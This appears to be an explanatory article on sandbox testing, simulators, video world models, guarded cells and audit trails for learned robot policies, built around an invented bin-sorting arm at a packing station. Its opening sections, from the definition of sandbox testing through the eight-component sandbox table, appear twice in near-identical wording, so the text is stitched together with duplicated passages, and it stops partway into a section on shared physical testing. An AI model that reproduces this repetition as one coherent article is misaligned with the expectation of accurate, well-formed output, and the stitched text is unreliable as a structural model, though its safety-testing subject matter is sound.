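# Sandbox testing and audit logs for learned robot policies before deployment

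## What sandbox testing of a learned robot policy involves

Sandbox testing means running a robot's controller in a simulation or a fenced-off physical cell before the robot works among people. Developers limit the harm the robot can do there, measure what it does, and keep a record that others can check. Sandbox testing matters most for robots whose behaviour comes from training, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow.

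A *learned policy* is a controller, trained from data or by trial and error, that maps sensor readings (and often an instruction) to robot actions. In behaviour cloning, a common training method, a person steers the robot through a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it can reproduce the person's action at each moment from the camera images and joint positions. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to models that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that choose from a set of preset skills. The best-known early example is RT-2. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), RT-2 added pretraining on web images and text to an earlier robot model, so that the robot could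 respond to a wider vocabulary than its demonstrations contained.

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether it can switch on a robot arm at a packing station. The arm runs a vision-language-action model (VLA) that sorts objects from a tray into bins, following instructions such as "glass jars to the left bin". A worker stands next to the arm and reaches into the same tray. Any numbers given for this arm are illustrations. The unit of evidence will be the *trial*, which is one run of the policy from a set starting state to success, failure, stop or time-out. Papers also call this a rollout or an episode.

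### Why reading the code settles little

In classical software, the designer models the problem and writes the rules. In machine learning, as Schiaffonati (2022) describes in *Explorative Experiments*, the designer chooses only a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm uses data to set the weights, the numbers that determine the output. Even the designer cannot fully explain why the model produces a particular answer. A reviewer who opens the bin-sorting policy will find ordinary code for running a network and a file of perhaps several billion weights, but cannot tell from either whether the gripper will close on a sleeve.

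Schiaffonati grants that all complex programs are unpredictable to some extent, but argues that a learned controller in a partly unknown environment is much less predictable, and that designers often discover basic facts about their systems only by experiment. For example, researchers on place recognition for autonomous vehicles had to run their networks to learn that those trained to categorise scenes did better than those trained to recognise objects. Code review is still useful for the speed limits, drivers and stop logic around the policy, which are ordinary software.

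### How small errors grow

A robot works in a closed loop. The policy receives a camera image and outputs a movement, which changes the next image it receives. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this dependence of later inputs on earlier actions breaks the usual supervised learning assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

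Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy errs with probability ε as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If errors had no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes per run would be εT. But an error can carry the arm into a situation that no demonstration covers, where, in the worst case, the policy errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then leads to a total of up to T − t + 1 mistakes. Summed over all possible first steps, the expected total is about εT²/2, which grows quadratically with T, as Ross and Bagnell's bound does. With a hypothetical error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per run if errors had no after-effects, and about 5 in the worst case.

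*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a misaligned grasp. On the packing station, the gripper might close a centimetre off-centre and tilt the jar. The wrist camera would then show a tilted jar, which no demonstrator produced, and the policy's next action would be close to a guess. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the general problem covariate shift, meaning that the data a policy receives in use differ from its training data.

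Robot actions are continuous quantities such as joint speeds, and for such actions an imitator's errors can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In some of these systems, with a smooth and deterministic expert, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands ended up doing better than every learned policy.

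This problem does not ruin every policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that well-spread demonstrations limit it, and their experiments suggest that outputting several actions at a time helps, as do diffusion policies (which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one). An older remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert says what to do in the states it reaches, and the learner is retrained on the answers. This reduces the growth of mistakes to linear in T. Finding out whether a particular policy drifts therefore requires testing it in closed loop.

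### Why accuracy on stored data is a poor substitute

Trials are slow, so developers would like a metric they can compute without running them. The obvious candidate is held-out error, which measures how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's when it is given stored images from demonstrations kept out of training.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested whether a policy's error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a low-cost arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study scored 82 saved versions of four kinds of policy on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 physical trials. Across model types trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The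 policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest pose, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot reveal because the demonstrator always moved.

Some of the reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies on predictions reaching 100 steps ahead and others on 24. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), and one succeeded in 38% of trials while the other succeeded in 73%. Almost all of that difference came from trials in which the policy failed to start. This comparison covers only one task on one cheap robot arm.

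Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger study of a very different robot, *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*. They trained 281 policies to grasp and insert a network-cable connector with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 physical trials. Only five of 67 offline metrics reliably tracked insertion success, and only within a single family of policies. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. None of the 67 tracked whether the hand picked up the connector, which the researchers think is probably because grasps fail at first contact, and replayed images do not reproduce that contact.

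Better offline metrics exist. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count errors only in the short stretches where precision decides the outcome, such as the grasp, and adjust for how the robot executes the predictions. Across 27 policies in simulation, their measure had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, against −0.61 for plain error, where −1 would be perfect. This makes it better for choosing which policies to test on the robot. Huang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it replaces trials, and even from a correct ranking the company could not learn how the top-ranked policy behaves when a hand enters the tray.

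### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition of it as a system that lets an untrusted application run with only essential permissions, usually without access to files or the network. This kind of sandbox works if it keeps the application within those permissions. Running the policy in one, even for a year, would not show the company how the policy handles jars.

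In robot testing, a *sandbox* is a bounded, instrumented setting, simulated or physical, in which developers test a policy to gather evidence while limiting the harm the policy can do. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines it as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. This definition excludes any setting that lacks a real boundary or a way of producing evidence, such as a fenced robot that nobody is recording or a filmed demonstration on an open shop floor.

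Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight components, written as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For a physical test of the bin-sorting arm, the company might specify them as follows.

| Component | What it covers | The bin-sorting arm |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (U) | The thing the trials exercise | One exact version of the policy, the software that turns its outputs into joint commands, the arm, gripper and cameras |
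| Environment (E) | The surroundings, real or modelled | Tray, bins, jars and cartons, lamps, and a padded dummy hand in place of the worker's |
| Boundary (B) | Limits on what the system can reach or damage | A fence with a gate that cuts power when it opens, caps on speed and force, no connection to the warehouse network |
| Controllable inputs (C) | What the testers can vary | Objects and their positions, wording of the instruction, lighting, the moment the dummy hand enters the tray |
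| Monitors (M) | What measures the trial | Overhead camera, joint sensors, a force sensor inside the dummy hand |
| Interventions (I) | Stops, limits or takeovers that change a trial's course | Emergency stop, automatic stop above a force limit, a tester with a remote control |
| Preserved record (A) | The evidence that remains afterwards | Logs, video, software versions and settings, a list of every trial including the aborted ones, approvals |
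| Residual risk (R) | Harm that remains possible despite the rest | Broken glass, or an injury to the tester who resets the tray |

Filling in such a table requires decisions that change the result. Suppose the arm swings at the dummy hand and the automatic stop halts it in time. The machine passed if the company counts the stop as part of the system under test, but the policy failed if the company counts the stop as an intervention. I would not call either choice wrong, but the company has to make it and write it down before the trials begin.

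## What sandbox testing of a learned robot policy involves

Sandbox testing means running a robot's controller in a simulation or a fenced-off physical cell before the robot works among people. Developers limit the harm the robot can do there, measure what it does, and keep a record that other people can check. This matters most for robots whose behaviour comes from training, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow.

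A *learned policy* is a controller, trained from data or by trial and error, that maps sensor readings (and often an instruction) to robot actions. One common training method is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's action at each moment from the camera images and joint positions. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to models that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among preset skills. RT-2 is an early example. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), it added pretraining on web images and text to the approach of an earlier robot model, RT-1, so that robots could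 respond to a more open vocabulary.

In an invented example, an arm at a packing station runs a VLA that sorts objects from a tray into bins, following instructions such as "glass jars to the left bin". A worker stands next to it and reaches into the same tray. The company wants to know whether it can switch the arm on. All numbers for this arm are illustrative. The unit of evidence is the *trial*, also called a rollout or an episode, which is one run of the policy from a set starting state to success, failure, stop or time-out.

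### Why reading the code settles little

In classical software, the designer models the problem and writes the rules. In machine learning, as Schiaffonati (2022) describes in *Explorative Experiments*, the designer chooses only a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm uses data to set the weights, the numbers that determine the output. Even the designer cannot fully explain why the finished model produces one answer and not another. A reviewer who opens the bin-sorting policy will find ordinary code for running a network and a file of perhaps several billion numbers, but cannot work out from either whether the gripper will close on a sleeve.

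Schiaffonati argues that a learned controller in a partly unknown environment is more fundamentally unpredictable than other complex programs, though all are unpredictable to some extent. She adds that designers often discover basic facts about their systems only by experiment. For instance, researchers on place recognition for autonomous vehicles had to run their networks to learn that some trained to categorise scenes did better than those trained to recognise objects. Code review is still useful for the speed limits, drivers and stop logic around the policy, which are ordinary software.

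### How small errors grow

A robot policy works in a closed loop. It receives a camera image and outputs a movement, which changes the next image it receives. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this breaks supervised learning's usual assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If errors had no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes per run would be εT. But an error can carry the arm into a situation that no demonstration covers, where, in the worst case, the policy errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then means up to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Multiplying by ε and summing over all steps gives about εT²/2. For example,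 with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes per run and the second about 5. Ross and Bagnell derived a bound that also grows with the square of T.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp. On the packing station, the gripper might close a centimetre off-centre and tilt the jar. The wrist camera then shows a tilted jar, which no demonstrator produced, so the policy's next action is close to a guess. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the general problem covariate shift, meaning that the data a policy encounters in use differ from the data it trained on.

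For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint speeds, errors can in theory grow faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. They proved that for some families of such systems, any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone can make errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands ended up doing better than every learned policy.

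Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth of mistakes. In their simulations, it also helped when policies output several actions at a time or used diffusion, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. An older remedy is DAgger, the method of *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on those labels. This brings the growth of mistakes back down to linear in T. Finding out whether a particular policy drifts therefore requires running it in a closed loop, where its actions affect what it observes next.

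### Why accuracy on stored data is a poor substitute

Trials are slow, so developers would like a metric they can compute without running the robot. The obvious candidate is held-out error, which measures how much the policy's actions differ from the human demonstrator's on stored images from demonstrations not used in training.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether error on held-out demonstrations predicts success for a low-cost arm that had to pick a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study scored 82 saved versions of four kinds of policy on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 physical trials. Across model types trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often (rank correlation +0.90). The policy type with the lowest error succeeded in 3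 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest pose, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot reveal because the demonstrator always moved.

Some of the reversal may be an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies on predictions reaching 100 steps ahead and others on predictions reaching only 24. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between two policies that were both scored over 50 steps. Their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but one succeeded in 38% of trials and the other in 73%, and failures to start explain almost all of the difference. The evidence is limited to one task on one low-cost robot arm.

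In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, a larger study on a very different robot, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They evaluated 281 policies for grasping and inserting a network-cable connector with a five-fingered hand, in about 1,700 physical trials. Only five of 67 offline metrics reliably tracked insertion success, and they did so within a single family of policies. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. None of the 67 tracked whether the hand picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suspect that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed images do not reproduce.

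*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a better offline metric. It counts errors only in the short stretches where precision decides the outcome, such as the grasp, and adjusts for how the robot executes its predictions. Across 27 policies in simulation, its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for plain error, where −1 would be perfect. This makes it more useful for choosing which policies to test on the robot. Huang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it replaces trials, and even a correct ranking would not show the company how the top-ranked policy behaves when a hand enters the tray.

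### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a system that lets an untrusted application run with only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to files or the network. Its purpose is containment, so the company could run its policy in such a sandbox without learning anything about how the policy handles jars.

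In robot testing, a *sandbox* is a bounded, instrumented setting, simulated or physical, in which developers test a policy to gather evidence while limiting the harm it can do. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines it as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. This definition excludes any setting that lacks a meaningful boundary, such as a filmed demonstration on an open shop floor, or a way of producing evidence, such as a fenced-off robot that nobody is recording.

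Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight components, which they write as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For a physical test of the bin-sorting arm, the company might fill them in as follows.

| Component | What it covers | The bin-sorting arm |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (U) | The thing the trials exercise | One exact version of the policy, the software that turns its outputs into joint commands, the arm, gripper and cameras |
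| Environment (E) | The surroundings, real or modelled | Tray, bins, jars and cartons, lamps, and a padded dummy hand in place of the worker's |
| Boundary (B) | Limits on what the system can reach or damage | A fence with a gate that cuts power when it opens, caps on speed and force, no connection to the warehouse network |
| Controllable inputs (C) | What the testers can vary | Objects and their positions, wording of the instruction, lighting, the moment the dummy hand enters the tray |
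| Monitors (M) | What measures the trial | Overhead camera, joint sensors, a force sensor inside the dummy hand |
| Interventions (I) | Stops, limits or takeovers that change a trial's course | Emergency stop, automatic stop above a force limit, a tester with a remote control |
| Preserved record (A) | The evidence that remains afterwards | Logs, video, software versions and settings, a list of every trial including the aborted ones, approvals |
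| Residual risk (R) | Harm that remains possible despite the rest | Broken glass, or an injury to the tester who resets the tray |

To fill in such a table, the company has to make decisions that change the result. Suppose the arm swings at the dummy hand and the automatic stop halts it in time. The machine passes if the company counts the stop as part of the system under test, but the policy fails if the company counts the stop as an intervention. Either choice is defensible, but the company has to make it and write it down before the trials begin.

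### What a result can claim

A *deployment claim* is a statement about the robot in its real setting that developers want their tests to support. Singh and colleagues distinguish it from the test result, which they propose stating in a fixed form: in this sandbox, under these assumptions, with these interventions and measurements, the system had this property over the executed trials, with this uncertainty. The result supports the deployment claim only as far as the assumptions justify applying it to the real setting.

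For the arm, a result in that form might read: "In the fenced cell, assuming that the 40 test objects resemble our stock and that the overhead camera catches every misplacement, policy version 12 put the object in the correct bin in 188 of 200 trials, with no takeovers." The 95% interval for this illustrative success rate is about 90% to 97%. It accounts only for chance variation between trials like these, so it does not cover objects outside the 40 or scenes that the testers could have set up but did not.

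The test's conclusions depend mostly on assumptions, which Singh and colleagues sort into six kinds. Fidelity concerns whether the dummy hand gives way like a real one, and coverage concerns which events the trials included. Observability concerns what the monitors can miss, such as a force spike too short for the sensor. Containment concerns the limits on harm during the test itself. Transfer concerns whether the result carries over to the packing station, which is hardest to justify when the trials ran in simulation, because the physical arm may behave differently. Governance covers who reviews the record and how it enters the decision. Once the company has written these assumptions down, critics can challenge them individually.

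The company wants to claim that the arm is safe beside a worker. The test doesn't establish this, because an arm can put jars in the correct bin and still hurt someone. In *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that reports task success separately from unsafe contacts, trajectories and object interactions, VLA policies frequently completed tasks while violating safety conditions. The claim also extends results from a dummy in 200 arranged scenes to a person on every future shift.

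Singh and colleagues consider a hypothetical VLA that has a high success rate in simulation, backed by a comparison of simulated and physical trials. Its developers conclude that it is safe in a workspace shared with people. If nobody has validated contact forces or the delay between sensing and acting, Singh and colleagues grade the support for that conclusion as weak, because they rate a claim no higher than its weakest necessary support. The comparison of task performance remains valid under the tested conditions. These grades are three researchers' judgements about a hypothetical set-up and involve no new experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since more sorting trials would not measure how hard the arm hits.

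### Why the test and the record need each other

An *audit trail* is a record of what developers tested, which versions and settings they used, what happened and who decided what, preserved so that someone else can check it. Without one, nobody else can verify the 188 successes. Even careful testers mislabel trials. In a set of 1,340 physical trials that Cowling used, an audit against the camera recordings had corrected 27 outcome labels. Without the recordings, those errors would have stayed in the data. Recording settings matters as much as recording outcomes. Singh and colleagues warn that if nobody records the test platform's configuration, a change in how the computer schedules its work can be mistaken for an improvement in the policy.

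A record also lets readers judge conditions that the testers did not control well. Cowling reports that the trials had light levels of 117 to 394 lux, while the demonstrations had about 500 lux, so dimmer light may have contributed to some of the failures.

However, good records cannot make up for a badly chosen test. Singh and colleagues describe a digital twin, a simulation tied to live data from a real machine, that accepts forged sensor data. Every log entry may be authentic, but "an intact audit log then documents the wrong experiment". The same problem can arise without an attacker. The company could run 10,000 trials with the bin-sorting arm and log each one perfectly without ever testing what the arm does when a hand is in the tray.

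## Choosing the test setting: simulators, video models and guarded physical trials

The company should choose its test setting last, so that it doesn't run 10,000 trials that are well recorded but test the wrong thing. It should first write down the deployment claim and the conditions under which the claim should hold. It should then list the ways the arm could injure someone or break something, and look for a setting in which those events can occur.

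### From the claim to the hazards

*Operating conditions* are the range of places, objects, people, loads and lighting that the company declares the robot is meant to work in. For the bin-sorting arm, they might be one packing station, dry jars and cartons of up to 1 kg, ceiling lamps plus daylight from one window, and one adult worker who may wear gloves and long sleeves. Each hazard within those conditions depends on a physical channel, such as vision or contact force, and cannot cause an accident in a test setting that leaves that channel out.

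| Hazard | Channel | What the setting must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on a gloved hand as if it were a carton | Vision | Camera images of gloves, sleeves and cartons in the station's own light |
| The gripper cracks a jar, or the arm presses a hand against the tray | Contact force | The mass, stiffness and friction of arm, jar and hand |
| The arm keeps moving towards a hand that entered after the last camera image | Timing | The delays between camera, policy and motors, including the occasional long one |
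| The worker reaches in at a moment or from a side that nobody planned for | Human movement | A person, or a stand-in that moves as variably as a person |

Singh and colleagues point out that a simulator can hide unsafe contact if its gripper yields in an idealised way or its clock lacks jitter, the small timing irregularities of real control computers. If the real arm fails only when its computer is late, a simulator with a perfect clock will not reproduce that failure, however many trials are run.

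### Physics simulators

A *physics simulator* computes motion and contact from equations and renders the resulting sensor images. It advances in small time steps, often of a few milliseconds or less. At each step the program adds up the forces on every moving part from motors, gravity and contacts, then updates the part's velocity and position. For a part of mass m under force F, with a step of length h, a common update is

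v′ = v + hF/m, x′ = x + hv′

At longer intervals, a renderer draws what the cameras would record, the policy returns an action, and the loop continues.

Contact is difficult to simulate. Solid objects cannot overlap, but their computed positions often do after a finite time step. Some simulators apply a spring force that grows with the overlap. Others solve for the force that would prevent it, and cap sideways friction at a fixed multiple of the force pressing the objects together. Both approaches replace the real deformation of glass, rubber and skin with a few values for stiffness, damping and friction that someone has to choose.

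Suppose the simulated arm hits a hand at 0.5 m/s with a moving mass equivalent to 4 kg, and the hand acts as a spring of stiffness k. All the kinetic energy, mv²/2, goes into compressing the spring, so the peak force is v√(km). An illustrative stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre gives a peak of 100 newtons, and 40,000 gives 200. The arm sorts jars equally well in simulation with either stiffness, so its success rate doesn't show which one is right.

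The simulator's step length also matters. If a half-kilogram glass jar hits a steel bin with a contact stiffness of 10 million newtons per metre, the contact lasts π√(m/k), or about 0.7 milliseconds. A simulator with 2-millisecond steps cannot resolve that impact. Its developers have to soften the contact or compress the impact into one step, so the computed peak force poorly predicts whether the jar will crack.

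A simulator can also pause its world while the policy computes the next action, but at the packing station the worker's hand keeps moving. Unless testers add realistic delays, the simulator leaves out this timing hazard.

Developers can narrow some of these gaps by measuring the real machine. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), robot maker X Square Robot's account of its own simulation benchmark, describes tuning the simulated arms' control settings until the simulated arms stayed within millimetres of the physical ones under identical commands. This validates the arm's motion, but not the force its fingers apply to glass.

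Even so, a simulator is a sensible place to begin. Testers can restart from the same state, run many copies in parallel and put a simulated hand under the gripper without hurting anyone. Simulators work best for questions about reach, order of movements and choice of bin, whose answers depend little on exact forces.

### Scenes rebuilt from camera scans

A policy trained on photographs of real places may fail in a simulator simply because the graphics look wrong. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning short videos of a real place into a simulated scene. The user films the background and the robot separately, for a few minutes each, with a printed board in view to fix the scale. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, then adjusts the position, orientation, size and opacity of many small coloured discs until images drawn from them match the video.

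This technique is a form of *Gaussian splatting*. It reproduces how a place looks from new angles, but the discs are not solid, so the software also extracts a surface mesh and loads it into Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, to compute collisions. The robot's discs move with the joints of the simulated arm. A generative model builds the loose objects from photographs, and the user arranges them and defines what counts as success. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human effort and less than an hour in total.

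The method can supply images from a wrist-mounted camera like the one on the bin-sorting arm. An earlier approach, which pasted pixels from real photographs behind the simulated robot, works only for cameras that stay still.

However, a scene can look right and still have the wrong physics. Jain and colleagues use Isaac Sim's default contact settings and let the user estimate each object's mass. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work by separating the objects in a single video, generating a mesh for each, and using a vision-language model to assign mass and friction. Across 12 scenes, its reconstructions had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.92, and three minutes of tuning per object raised them to between 0.93 and 0.99. Accurate shapes are not enough to assess contact hazards, though, since a full opaque jar can look exactly like an empty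 one, so the company would do better to weigh its jars.

The rebuilt images were also less faithful than they look to people. Jain and colleagues ran a hybrid test in which the dynamics were real but the policies received simulated images, and concluded that visual mismatch was the main source of error. They suspect the mismatch comes from small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects. To correct for it, they briefly fine-tune each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this step, the rebuilt scenes did not rank policies reliably.

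If the company fine-tunes version 12 of its policy to suit the simulator, it tests a modified copy, but the worker will stand next to the original. Testing a modified copy may be acceptable for choosing among several policies, but a claim about one version needs a check that the copy behaves like the original. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their main evaluation without fine-tuning policies for the simulator.

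### One faithful copy or many simple scenes

Researchers disagree about what a good simulated test should contain. Jain and colleagues argue for copying real scenes closely, because people who deploy a robot often want to know how it will perform in one particular place. A company would learn little about its own packing station from an average over many kitchens and offices. Copying also preserves details that a designer of artificial scenes might not think of, such as a window's reflection in a tray.

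Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, take the opposite approach. They argue that even minor differences between a simulated copy and the original can mislead developers who keep improving a policy's simulated score, because the gains may not carry over to the real robot. Their own benchmark, EgoGym, gives up realistic images for speed and variety. It runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo, draws from 915 objects for its picking task, and generates doors and drawers of random dimensions, with random textures and distracting objects. This variety would make it hard for a policy to overfit to any one scene.

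EgoGym is fast enough to run during training. Cui and colleagues noticed that one version of their policy often failed to lift objects far enough. They traced this to demonstrations with long stretches of almost no movement after the grasp, and filtered those stretches out for the next version. They also sent four versions to an evaluator who did not know the simulated results. The results of the evaluator's 250 physical trials agreed well with those of 5,000 simulated trials per version, although four versions of one policy on one task are limited evidence.

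The effort needed to rebuild scenes is also disputed. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* argues that large-scale testing is impractical because rebuilding a scene can take more than an hour. The company instead promotes its own platform, RoboLab, in which users place objects from a library and write an instruction. An hour is trivial for someone with one packing station, but 1,000 scenes at 20 minutes of human effort each would take about 330 hours.

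The two approaches can be combined. SimFoundry, developed partly by NVIDIA researchers, starts from a copy and generates "digital cousins", variants with different objects, layouts or tasks that still allow the same kinds of action. X Square Robot calibrates its simulated robots to the hardware but randomises the scenes. It collects training demonstrations in a separate simulated green-screen booth so that policies cannot memorise the test. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in its training data and in 34.3% under new ones, a drop that a test limited to familiar conditions would not have shown.

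For the bin-sorting arm, a copy of the station is the better starting point because the deployment claim is about that station. The company should then vary the copy across the full range of permitted operating conditions, including new jar labels and evening light. Jain and colleagues, Ranawaka and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues all report that their simulated scores track physical results, but their tasks had no person within reach, so the company has to add gloved hands itself to learn anything about them.

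### Video world models

A *video world model* is a learned model that predicts the next camera images from past images and robot actions. Here it is used as a simulator, which avoids writing equations for friction or cloth. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) first train a network to compress each camera image into a small array of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. They then train a second network to predict the next array from recent arrays and robot actions. To test a policy, they give it the predicted image, feed its action back into the model, and repeat.

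Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors can accumulate, as they do in the policy itself. In earlier models that Wang and colleagues tested, the robot drifted out of position and details blurred as the video went on. They reduce the problem by adding slight noise to past frames during training, so the model learns to work from imperfect inputs. Their version ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. It also handled rope and piles of small objects, which are awkward to describe in a physics simulator.

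A video model can mislead testers by showing contact that looks plausible but is physically false. A model trained to reproduce images has no built-in rule that a jar stays put unless something pushes or lifts it. It might show a jar rising with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it, and a tester would record a success. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an open video model, often hallucinated heavily when the robot touched objects, which made trials hard to score and led to clear misrankings of policies. They acknowledge that video models have done better in narrower settings, and Wang and colleagues' tasks were of that kind.

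Video models have further limitations when testing for hazards to the worker. The model outputs pictures, so testers cannot read a contact force from it. At 15 frames per second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 3 cm between images, and a brief impact can fall between two frames. The training data matter most, because if no recording shows the arm striking a hand, the model's picture of that event is a guess. A video model could help the company find out how the policy handles a crumpled paper bag, but testers should not use it to decide whether the arm is safe to touch.

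### Deployed software and real hardware

Besides the policy, the finished product includes camera drivers, network links, a program that turns policy outputs into joint commands, and a motor controller. In a software-in-the-loop test, the company runs the product's software against a simulated plant, the engineers' term for the machine and its surroundings. This can catch swapped camera streams, wrong units or a queue that keeps sending old commands, but not a real camera that delivers images late, because the simulated camera behaves as its programmer expected.

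A *hardware-in-the-loop* test runs the real controller or real devices against a simulated environment. Singh and colleagues describe one for a mobile warehouse robot, in which the deployed controller works in a simulated warehouse while a real gripper handles a real load inside a guarded area. The testers vary object placement, inject delays, and record forces and command times. A safety relay trips if the contact force exceeds the permitted range. Singh and colleagues still list human contact and untested combinations of delays as residual risks.

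Timing is the main reason to build such a rig. As an illustration, if the bin-sorting arm takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a camera image and moves at 0.5 m/s, it travels 10 cm before it can react to a hand. If one response in a thousand takes 0.6 seconds, the arm sometimes travels 30 cm. These slow responses would barely change the average delay, so the testers need the time of every command.

### Guarded cells and supervised field trials

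A *guarded cell* is a physical test area where barriers, limits and stop circuits restrict what the robot can do. The robot grips real glass, and a force sensor in the dummy hand measures how hard the robot hits it. Trials are slower because someone has to reset the tray each time. Jain and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials per policy and task but only 20 physical ones per policy and scene. The results also cover only the conditions in the cell. If it has no window, the trials will not show how the policy copes with low winter sun.

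Human movement is the hardest channel to reproduce in a test cell. A motorised dummy hand follows a programme based on the testers' own idea of how people reach into trays. A real worker gets tired, talks to colleagues and adapts to the machine. After the arm has paused at the same point fifty times, the worker may start to reach in early, counting on the next pause.

A supervised field trial puts the arm at its real station, next to a real worker, with someone ready to stop it. (A trial overseen by a regulator may form part of a regulatory sandbox.) This is the first setting that includes the worker's natural behaviour, and it should come only after earlier tests have made serious injury unlikely. If the supervisor stops the arm as it nears a sleeve, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. A week without incidents also provides little evidence about rare events.

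The table sets out these settings in the order in which the company might use them.

| Setting | Assumption it removes | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | A policy that copies stored demonstrations well will also succeed in a closed loop | Wrong forces or images go unnoticed |
| Rebuilt scene | Generic graphics are close enough to the real station | Developers fit the policy to one copy |
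| Video world model | Someone can write equations for bags, sleeves and other soft things | Testers score invented contacts as real |
| Deployed software with a simulated plant | The research code and the production code behave alike | Errors in the simulated devices look like product faults, or hide them |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Computers, cameras and motors respond on time | Moving parts can damage equipment or pinch a tester |
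| Guarded cell | Simulated contact resembles contact with real jars | Glass breaks, and someone has to enter the cell to reset it |
| Supervised field trial | Dummies and test staff behave like the worker | An ordinary worker is within reach of a policy with a short record |

The company does not have to use every setting. It can skip the video model if all its objects are rigid, and a claim about correct bins may need only the guarded cell. Testing can also return to an earlier setting. When the arm drops a jar in the cell, engineers may reproduce the drop in simulation, change the policy and repeat the earlier tests, because the new version has not yet passed them.

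### Shared physical testing

Few developers own enough robots to test a policy widely, and those who test their own product have an interest in the result. Several research programmes therefore share robots or evaluators. AutoEval, a 2025 system, automates physical evaluation. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) describes it as one of the earlier online systems that offered only a few tasks on one or two machines.

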